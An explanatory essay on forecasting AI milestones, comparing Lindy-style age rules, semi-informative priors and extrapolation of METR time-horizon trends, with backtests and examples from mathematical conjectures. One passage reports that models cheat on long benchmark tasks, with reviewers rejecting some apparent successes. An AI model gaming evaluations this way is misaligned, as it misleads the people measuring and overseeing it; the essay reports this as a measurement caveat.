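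If research effort has always grown 20% a year, total effort also grows 20% a year. Every calendar year then brings the same proportional increase and the same chance of a landmark, so Peter's estimate is again 9.5 years. This is a reason to take his original estimate seriously even though the field is expanding, but it depends on the expansion continuing. Total effort has multiplied by 5.7 since the transformer. If the number of researchers stopped growing today, total effort would take about 25 years to multiply by 5.7 again.

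Tadepalli's estimates are at least compatible with this. Each doubling of the research done so far makes AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient, so they do that much more with the same compute. But the 95% interval for the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The model also assumes proportional returns without testing them, and it measures reductions in the compute needed for the same performance on existing tasks, which could come from many small improvements without any landmark.

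Researchers may also be exploring fewer ideas. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treated each noun in the abstracts as an idea, and counted it as active from when it became established in several papers until it had been out of regular use for three years. The number of active ideas rose after the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 and again after the transformer. Each time, it later fell below the fitted growth curve, modestly after the first breakthrough and severely after the second.

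Meanwhile, more than half of the researchers who changed topic moved into AI, and the papers concentrated on a smaller set of keywords. Lu and colleagues think that a dominant approach uses up the variety that its successor would have drawn on. If so, the effort to find alternatives to the transformer could be growing much more slowly than AI research as a whole, or even shrinking.

Counting nouns is a crude way to measure new ideas. A new architecture might need no new vocabulary, as when the transformer reused "attention". A new product name, meanwhile, could be counted as a new idea. Lu and colleagues also say their data cannot predict which line of research will lead to the next breakthrough. Still, their result is a good reason not to use total headcount as Peter's clock.

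### When AI does some of the research

All these measures count people, and AI systems now do part of the work. *From AGI to ASI* expects AI research to get harder over time, as other research does, but says it is unclear whether the slowdown has begun. It argues that automation could raise output by far more than growing difficulty lowers it.

There is no agreed measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. According to Tadepalli, each leading developer reports different statistics on how much AI speeds up its research. In the most detailed attempt, Favaro and Wright (2026) sorted Anthropic's model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see whether the automated tasks include the ones that lead to new designs.

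Tadepalli instead infers the share from METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. On the baseline figures, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. But a task can be short without being easy, as thinking of self-attention may have been.

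The tasks left to people also limit how much automation helps. If AI could do half of all research tasks in unlimited quantity, total research capacity would rise by a factor of at most 5.9 under Tadepalli's baseline for how well one task can substitute for another. If effort jumped that much tomorrow and then kept growing 20% a year, Peter's effort-based median would fall from 3.3 years to under nine months. But that factor doesn't include the compute needed to run experiments, and a new architecture has to be trained before anyone knows whether it works.

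More output doesn't necessarily mean a wider search, either. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, while the range of topics that science covers shrinks by almost 5%. A forecaster who counted those papers as effort would predict a new paradigm sooner, even though the work mostly goes into established ones.

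### Advances that have never happened

Gott's rule gives poor forecasts when little time has elapsed. A week after the transformer appeared, the rule gave even odds of a successor within another week. Nobody familiar with research would have believed that. The same problem affects any forecast of something that has never happened, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Tom Davidson, working for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, applied Laplace's rule to AGI by treating each year since the Dartmouth workshop as a trial. By this rule, the field's founders should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Defining a trial as a month would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Even after 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson thinks is too high because the initial probabilities were absurdly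 high.

The repair is to choose a more reasonable chance for the first trial, say 1/N. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly the forecaster gives up hope. Davidson mostly sets v at 1. The median number of trials still to come is then N + n − 1. When n is small the forecast rests on N, and when n is much larger than N the result is close to Lindy's law. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior, because N contains some outside knowledge about how hard such things are.

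That knowledge comes from comparisons with other projects. Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies or discoveries that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, the cautious estimate from this class is 1/300 a year. Well-known mathematical conjectures were resolved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. The rarity of inventions that transformed society suggests a rate below 1/130. Davidson chooses a central value of 1/300 and a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and considers all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

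The next choice is what counts as a trial. Davidson rejects the plain researcher-year, the unit in Peter's effort-based estimate. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, that definition concentrates the probability of success in a narrow period, which is the false confidence that gave Peter his 95% by 2042. The preferred version is a 1% increase in all the research done so far, and a third version uses a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, were:

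| One trial is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The later rows are higher because Davidson expected researchers and compute to grow unusually fast, which would fit many trials into those 16 years. His cautious compute forecast had the most expensive training run costing $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Davidson's central estimate was 8% after he combined all three definitions and allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

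An advantage of a low first-trial probability is that the starting date matters less. At 1/1000 a year, the chance by 2036 is 1.5% whether counting starts in 1956 or 2000. At 1/50, it is 12% starting from 1956 and 19% starting from 2000. The drawback is that the answer depends mostly on N, which Davidson thinks reasonable people could set at least three times higher or lower.

Another objection is that the model gives every trial the same unknown chance of success, so AGI was as likely in 1957 as in any later year. AGI probably requires several inventions in sequence, which nobody could have completed in the first year. Davidson tested a model with sequential steps and found that after about 50 years, its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This holds only if both models give the same chance of success within the first century and the forecaster doesn't know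 how many steps remain.

The most serious objection is that the method uses the fact that AGI has not arrived but ignores everything AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were so far from general. By 2026 the omitted evidence suggests they are too low. Running the calendar-year version forward to December 2026 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, lower than before because six more years have passed without AGI and only ten remain. The method is a poor guide to AGI because its estimate fell over six years in which AI improved enormously. Tadepalli cites METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.

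It suits Peter's question better, because there is no similar measurement of how close anyone is to replacing the transformer. He could use the seven years between deep learning and the transformer as the median he would have given in 2017, which makes N equal to 8. After nine full years without a successor, his median is another 16 years. If he used the 43-year gap before deep learning instead, his median would be another 52 years.

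## Extending a measured capability trend to a date

No measurement shows how close anyone is to replacing the transformer, but several show how fast AI systems are getting better at particular kinds of work. If the question is when AI will cross a capability threshold, a forecaster can set aside the list of landmarks and use those measurements:

1. Choose a metric with room to grow.
2. Fit a trend to the best results so far. If they have grown exponentially, the doubling time describes the whole trend.
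3. Choose a threshold in the metric's own units.
4. Count the doublings between the current level and the threshold, and multiply by the doubling time.

date = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

Ruth tries this with METR's time horizons. Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, on tasks with checkable answers. Ruth's threshold is a working month, or 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

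log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.63

METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was one doubling every seven months. At that pace, 2.63 doublings take 18.4 months, which gives a date of June 2028. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, which shortens the wait to 344 days and moves the date to mid-November 2027. The doubling time in the November 2026 report is 3.6 months, which shortens the wait to nine and a half months and moves the date to September 2027. All three dates are slightly late because Ruth is counting from today instead of from the release of the 27-hour model.

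### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI model then tries each task several times, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success p to the task's length t:

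p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the success probability p is one half, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. Success is 80% when t = h × 4^(−1/β). If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of under seven hours, and Ruth would need two more doublings to reach a working month at that reliability. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so she could use the same doubling time and add about seven months to her September date.

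A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. The model's 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new contractor two hours, and someone who knows the project would probably finish it sooner.

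The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Models also cheat, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The November 2026 report uses a new set of tasks, some of them much longer.

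### How much the fitting window matters

A forecaster also has to decide which models to include. The table shows METR's doubling times for three windows, on both the old tasks and the January 2026 tasks. For each doubling time on the January 2026 tasks, it also shows the projected date for reaching a time horizon of one working month.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
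|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | May 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | November 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | July 2027 |

(METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row combines old and new results.)

The choice of window moves the date by nine months. That range is small compared with Peter's forecasts only because the threshold is close. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 doublings, and Ruth's dates for it run from June 2028 to April 2030.

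A trend fitted to a short window follows recent changes better but uses fewer models, so each result affects it more. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR estimated 89 days for the whole period since 2024, using newer models and revised tasks.

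Revising old results can also change the slope. METR lowered its estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. If Ruth drew a line through only those two models, released 32 months apart, the doubling time would fall from 172 days to 151, and progress would appear more than a tenth faster even though neither model had changed.

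Errors that affect all the horizons equally are less of a problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move Ruth's September date by about four months in either direction.

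The way METR assigned tasks could have biased the slope. If it gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average expert would need. Recent horizons would then be too short, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

Ruth's formula assumes that going from 27 hours to 54 is as large a step as going from one hour to two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a similar assumption with METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Their starting point was a version of METR's curve in which all models share the same β:

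ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Each model has its own ability α. A task's difficulty rises by the same amount whenever its length doubles.

The first alternative replaces log₂ t with a flexible curve f(log₂ t) that never falls. The second adds item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students. In this version, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and related tasks tend to be hard or easy together. It also accounts for how often a model's repeated attempts at a task have the same result. In the data, 83% of sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the attempts were independent.

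The fitted difficulty curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth. Both alternatives scored better on average than the standard curve on all 12 measures of accuracy.

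Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. All three methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the finding hardly affects Ruth's starting level, but it matters more for her threshold. The tasks in this analysis went up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that. Her date is too late if there is another flat stretch between 30 and 167 hours, because models will cross it quickly, and too early if the curve gets steeper there.

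### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measured horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's comparison for September 2026 implies that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes.

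Going from 12 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.7 doublings. At 3.6 months each, AI would be able to do a month of OpenAI's everyday work, at 80% reliability, in late 2029. Naam also finds that the internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the extrapolated one. The comparison is open to objection because Naam has no equivalent data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies, and because the extrapolated figures come from a general index of AI ability, as METR had not measured the models directly. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible. Even so, Ruth should at least describe her September 2027 date as a forecast about METR's kind of task.

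The same limit applies to work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from the November report. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to choices such as which line of research to pursue.

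### Whether the curve is levelling off

Exponential growth in a real quantity eventually stops, often by following a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that steepens until an inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. The early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential. METR declined to fit a sigmoid because it saw no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

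Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one anyway. They used the 15 models in METR's data that had been the best of their time, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and the curve

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

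A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models released just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling was roughly three to four hours. METR had already measured a longer horizon, 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but the paper's data did not include that model. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for that horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the ceiling. The latest figure of 27 hours is about eight times the ceiling.

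The fit failed partly because it minimised squared errors in minutes. Missing a 173-minute horizon by 20% adds about 1,200 to the total, while missing a 4-minute horizon by 100% adds only 16. The last few models therefore determined almost the whole curve, although their horizons were the least certain. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of 20% counts the same at any horizon length.

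Ge and colleagues did not present the curve as a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their second model gives a better account of how growth might end. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" ability comes from a bigger model and more training data, and "reasoning" ability comes from training the model to work through intermediate steps. Each follows its own sigmoid, and the fit put the inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, growth looked exponential because reasoning began to improve quickly just as base ability was slowing down, and it will continue only if another source of improvement speeds up as reasoning slows.

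They also proved that a product of many sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until the last inflection point, then levels off. In that simplified model, the growth rate at any time is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet reached their inflection points, so it can only fall. But METR measured a doubling time that has become shorter, meaning that growth has sped up. Growth can speed up only if a new technology starts contributing, which the fitted version allows because reasoning applies only to models trained for it.

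Astral Codex Ten puts this paper first in a list of premature sigmoid predictions. Second is a series of official forecasts that yearly solar power installations would soon level off, though they kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations' birth-rate projections are third.

Alexander chose the examples in the catalogue because they were wrong, so they show that the mistake is common but not how often predictions of levelling off are right. Someone who predicts every year that a trend is about to end will be wrong until the year it ends. The airspeed trend in his catalogue did end, after several generations of engine, when ramjets reached their limit and no country had enough reason to pay for anything faster.

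### The case for expecting a slowdown

A better argument for slower progress is based on what has driven the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. Training compute had also been growing three- to fourfold a year, and the later speed-up did not require it to grow faster. The post suggests that developers got the extra progress cheaply by expanding reinforcement learning, which had been a very small share of their spending.

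Suppose a developer uses 99 units of compute for basic training and 1 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by ten raises the total from 100 to 109. Doing so again raises it to 199, and a third time to 1,099. The first increase adds only 9% to the total, but the third makes it about five and a half times as large. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the whole compute budget. The post therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, and a further slowdown after 2030, when continued scaling would cost trillions of dollars.

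One of its readers pointed out that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower trend after o3's release in April 2025. If so, models were sometimes finishing more of the long tasks, but their reliability on those tasks was improving no faster than before. METR considers the two trends very similar, which counts against this.

The 3.6-month doubling time in the November 2026 report shows no return to the old pace, but it does not rule out a recent one. If the doubling time had lengthened from 3.6 to seven months half a year ago, the best horizon today would be only 43% lower than otherwise. That difference would be hard to detect, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers a twelvefold range. Going from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 27 hours took about a year, or roughly five months per doubling, which weakly suggests slower growth. But METR measured those horizons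 on different sets of tasks, so its own fitted figure is the better guide.

Even if the slowdown comes, it will not delay a nearby threshold by much. If horizons double every 3.6 months until June 2027 and every seven months after that, they reach 167 hours in late December 2027, three months later than without the slowdown. The same slowdown delays the 2,000-hour threshold by about 15 months.

### How long the trend will last

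Ruth's dates also depend on the trend lasting until then. The age-based formula gives the seven-year-old era of scaling a 22% chance of ending within two years, the same figure Alexander gives.

Whether this applies to Ruth's forecast depends on what counts as the end of a trend. Alexander's version of the rule is about how long a trend will last before it "changes shape", and the time horizon trend has already changed shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted the next six months, repeating the test as it added each later result. On three measures, including METR's horizons, two straight lines described the results best, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. The reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, began at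 a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve in five attempts without tools, showed no acceleration.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found does not seem to explain this speed-up, even though leading models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025. Their estimates of ability, which they did not convert into task lengths, follow METR's trend almost exactly. Epoch AI also found the speed-up in measures that do not use human completion times.

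The trend may have changed again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. The assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

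Each change of pace gives the trend a different age.

| What counts as the trend | Start | Age in years | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The era of scaling | 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| The faster pace of reasoning models | September 2024 | 2.2 | 48% |
| The faster pace at Anthropic | October 2025 | 1.2 | 63% |

A speed-up ends the old trend if the trend is defined as a constant doubling time, but not if it is defined as horizons doubling at least every seven months, as they have on average since 2019. The second definition is usually more useful for forecasting a threshold date, because a speed-up only brings the date forward. Ruth's June 2028 date depends on the old pace lasting another year and a half, which has an 82% chance given that the trend is seven years old. Her September 2027 date depends on the faster pace lasting another nine and a half months, which has a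 74% chance if that pace is dated from September 2024.

The change in 2024 is also a small test of Lindy's law. In January 2022 the trend was 2.9 years old, counting from GPT-2 in February 2019, so the median date for a change was late 2024, which was almost exactly right. But a forecaster using the same law in January 2024 would have put the chance of a change by that September at only one in eight, and the median date near the end of 2028. A single change cannot show which forecast was better calibrated. Neither forecast could have predicted whether progress would speed up or slow down, because the age of a trend does not indicate the direction of the change.

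Alexander offers the rule only for people who treat AI progress as a complete mystery. Someone who accepts that scaling will become prohibitively expensive around 2030 has identified a time scale, so Caves's objection applies. The rule gives the era of scaling a 64% chance of lasting another four years, but that person should probably choose a lower figure.

### The inventions behind the trend

A trend can give the right date for a threshold without any information about how developers will reach it. METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 5.4 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, models would have reached an hour in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 56 minutes in February 2025. This comparison makes the method look more accurate than it should, because METR estimated the seven-month doubling time partly from these models. With METR's revised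 figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the predicted date would be August 2025. A forecaster in 2023 could not have learned from this calculation that developers were about to train models to reason, or that this would start to work in 2024.

Even after a trend changes slope, the causes are hard to separate. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more compute when models answered questions, relied more on reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. Its "reasoning" label covers all three, so the change in slope does not show how much each contributed.

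Ge and colleagues interpret METR's extrapolation as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain the trend. If they are right, Ruth's forecast includes an unstated assumption that these breakthroughs will continue. That assumption is fairly weak for a threshold less than a year away, since developers may reach it by improving existing methods. It matters much more for a threshold ten doublings away.

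It still would not give Peter a date for a successor to the transformer. Horizons could reach 167 hours in September 2027 through larger training runs, a series of small improvements or a new architecture, and the first two would leave him still waiting. A slowdown would be just as hard to interpret, because researchers might have run out of ideas, or they might have found a better design and not yet scaled it up.

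## Scoring both approaches against what happened

Backtesting a forecasting method means working out what it would have predicted at an earlier date and comparing that with what happened. The test works only if the forecaster fixes the list of landmarks or the metric beforehand and uses nothing learned after the forecast date. It must also include waits that have not yet ended, because the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished, and leaving them out favours methods that predict short ones.

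Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that how often a forecaster is right depends entirely on how hard the questions are. Anyone can have a perfect record on whether the sun will rise. Similarly, someone who predicts that the next landmark will arrive between tomorrow and the year 3000 will almost certainly be right, but the prediction tells Ruth and Peter nothing. A good scoring rule therefore rewards both calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen) and precision, rather than just counting correct forecasts. It also gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe.

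For yes-or-no questions, the usual choice is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For dates, the logarithmic score is more convenient because it can handle open gaps. If w is the wait so far, or the whole wait if the landmark has arrived, then

score = ln f(w) if the landmark arrived

score = ln S(w) if the gap is still open

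Here f is the forecast's probability density and S is its survival function. A higher score is better. A vague forecast spreads its probability thinly, so f is low everywhere, and an overconfident one has a very low f when it is wrong. If one method's total is 0.69 (ln 2) above another's, that method gave twice as much probability to what happened.

### Forecasts from 2012, 2017 and 2022

Suppose three methods had been used to predict when the next entry on Alexander's list would arrive, at the end of 2012, 2017 and 2022. The first applies Gott's rule to the age of the latest landmark. The second assumes a constant rate and uses every gap since the perceptron in 1958. The third fits the power-law process, whose rate can rise. If every landmark arrived in the middle of its year, the actual waits were 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5 years. The table gives each method's median predicted wait in years, then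 its total score.

| Forecast made at the end of | Actual wait | Gott's rule | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 22.6 | 17.3 |
| 2017 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 9.0 |
| 2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Total score | | −8.97 | −9.72 | −8.67 |
| Total with a forecast from 2024, still open | | −10.55 | −9.86 | −8.97 |

Gott's rule had the closest median every time, but the rising-rate forecast scored slightly better. At the end of 2017 the transformer was six months old, so Gott's rule gave a 67% chance of another landmark within a year and only a 10% chance of a wait of at least 4.5 years. The rising-rate forecast was too late, but it was spread out enough to give some probability to an earlier date.

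The last row adds a forecast from the end of 2024, when test-time reasoning was also six months old. Nothing new has joined the list in the nearly two years since, and Gott's rule gave that only a 21% chance. With this forecast added, Gott's rule falls from second place to last, so a backtest should include the open gap.

None of this is strong evidence. In the three completed forecasts, the rising rate assigned only 1.35 times as much probability to what happened as Gott's rule did. The difference between their scores also varied so much between forecasts that the average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 250 forecasts like these. Only the longest timelines of AI research list that many landmarks.

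The test also uses hindsight, because Alexander wrote his list in 2026. Few people at the end of 2017 would have put a six-month-old translation model on a list of the great advances in AI. Someone who overlooked it would have counted from deep learning and used a median of 7.5 years, which would have raised the score for that forecast from −3.91 to −2.96. This counts against the test, because a forecaster should not score better for missing such an important paper.

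Ruth's method of extending the ratio between gaps would have done worst. In 2012 she would have had gaps of 9 and 43 years, so she would have predicted that the next gap would be 4.8 times as long as the last and that the next landmark would arrive in about 2216.

Only the 2012 forecast on Peter's list has been settled. Gott's rule pointed to the middle of 2015 for it, two years before the transformer. The 2017 and 2022 forecasts both depend on when the same successor arrives, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence. When applied in 2017, the rule gave a 5% chance that the wait would last until now, compared with 58% when applied in 2022.

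### Calibrated but often far off

The medians from Gott's rule were too early all three times because each forecast came in the first half of a gap. A Lindy estimate is too short throughout the first half of a gap and too long throughout the second, so at a randomly chosen moment it is equally likely to err in either direction. Ord shows that this holds for any distribution of lifespans. It holds even for people, whose remaining life expectancy falls as they get older.

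An estimate can be equally likely to err in either direction and still be inaccurate. If landmarks arrived exactly ten years apart, the Lindy estimate would be too early half the time, too late half the time, and wrong by five years on average, even though anyone who had noticed the pattern could predict each date exactly.

The same thing happens with Alexander's recent gaps of seven, five and two years. Over the 14 years from 2010 to 2024, the Lindy estimate would have missed by 2.8 years on average. Someone who always answered "two and a half years" would have been too early exactly as often as too late, and would have missed by only 1.6 years on average. Nobody could have chosen that answer at the time, because it depends on knowing the gaps in advance, but the comparison shows how inaccurate a calibrated estimate can be. Ord notes that the Lindy estimate is the most accurate one only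 when lifespans follow the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a short blog post, tests age-based forecasting on the wheeled changing huts that swimmers used from about 1735 to 1920. If someone had estimated every year that the bathing machine was halfway through its life, their estimate of its total lifespan would have been within 25% of the truth only between 1805 and 1851, a quarter of the time. The same fraction applies to anything with a beginning and an end, because doubling the age gives an estimate within 25% of the total lifespan only when the age is between 37.5% and 62.5% of that total.

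The post also finds that 1.25 is the multiplier with the most hits. Predicting a total lifespan of 1.25 times the current age works 40% of the time, but the estimate is too short for the first 80% of anything's life. A forecaster who chose a method by counting hits would pick this one and keep predicting the end too early.

### Broadway plays and world leaders

Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. According to Ord, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the 95% interval. Gott also tested the rule on the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. He reported a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided and assuming that nobody would stay in office past the age of 100. That rate corresponds to 295 leaders inside the interval and 17 outside, compared with about 16 outside if the rule were perfectly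 calibrated.

These results match the rule almost exactly, but they are weak evidence that it can predict anything. Caves argues that any sample chosen without regard to age should pass the same test. On an ordinary day, about 95% of plays will be in the middle 95% of their runs, so Gott's tests mainly confirm that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day for theatres and governments.

The intervals are also extremely wide, with an upper limit 1,521 (39 × 39) times the lower one. The Genetic Genealogist's *The Copernican Principle* lists two of the forecasts that count as correct. *Miss Saigon* had been running for 777 days, so the interval for its remaining run went from 20 days to 83 years. It ran for another 2,803 days, 3.6 times the Lindy estimate. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been running for 24 days and ran for another 765, 32 times the estimate.

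A more useful test would compare Gott's rule with a forecaster who knows something about the subject. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when Gott's paper appeared. The rule gave even odds that he would be out of office by the start of October 1993. Anyone who knew the constitution would have expected him to leave in January 1997 or January 2001, barring death, resignation or removal. He left in January 2001, inside Gott's interval of three days to 13.6 years. Both forecasts were right by Gott's standard, but the one based on the constitution would have had a far better logarithmic score.

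### Old mathematical problems

Mathematical conjectures are closer to Peter's question, because proving one depends on someone finding the right idea, and most have clear dates. In November 2025 the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was 166 years old. Gott's rule put the chance of a proof within a year at 1/167, or 0.6%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude.

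A 0.6% forecast gets a logarithmic score of −5.1 if the event happens, which is very poor for a single question. A 5% forecast would have scored −3.0. But people single out the Riemann hypothesis because it now has a proof. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 167 problems a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, about one should be solved each year on average, and anyone who scored only that one would conclude that the forecaster was bad.

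Adding more successes doesn't remove the bias. In July, Alpöge used AI to settle the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra (Fortune, 2026). Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. A year before each result, Gott's rule would have given the problem about a 1% chance of being settled within the year. Both belong to a list that someone compiled after the results came in. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper about a new benchmark of open problems, calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because AI developers rarely disclose how many problems they tried. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

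A fair test uses a list of problems fixed in advance. The prediction market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses the conjectures that Wikipedia listed as open on 1 August 2025. For a problem that is *a* years old, Gott's rule gives a probability of 1/(*a* + 1) that it is solved within a year. The sum of these probabilities over the list is the expected number of solutions. If all 129 problems were 75 years old, the expected number would be 129/76, or about 1.7. The forecaster then compares this with the number solved, and scores every problem, including those that stayed open. The market depends only on whether AI solves at least one, so a single solution can settle it. At one point traders put the chance of this happening before 2027 at 13%.

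The forecaster also needs a rival method. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and estimated what fraction remain open at each age. It used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each unsolved conjecture for as long as it has been open. Suppose that of four conjectures, one was solved after 20 years, one is still open at 50, one was solved after 100, and one is still open at 160. The estimated fraction still open drops to three quarters at age 20. The conjecture that is only 50 years old leaves the count before age 100, when one of the remaining two is solved and the estimate halves to three eighths. Using only the two solved conjectures would make the typical wait look much shorter.

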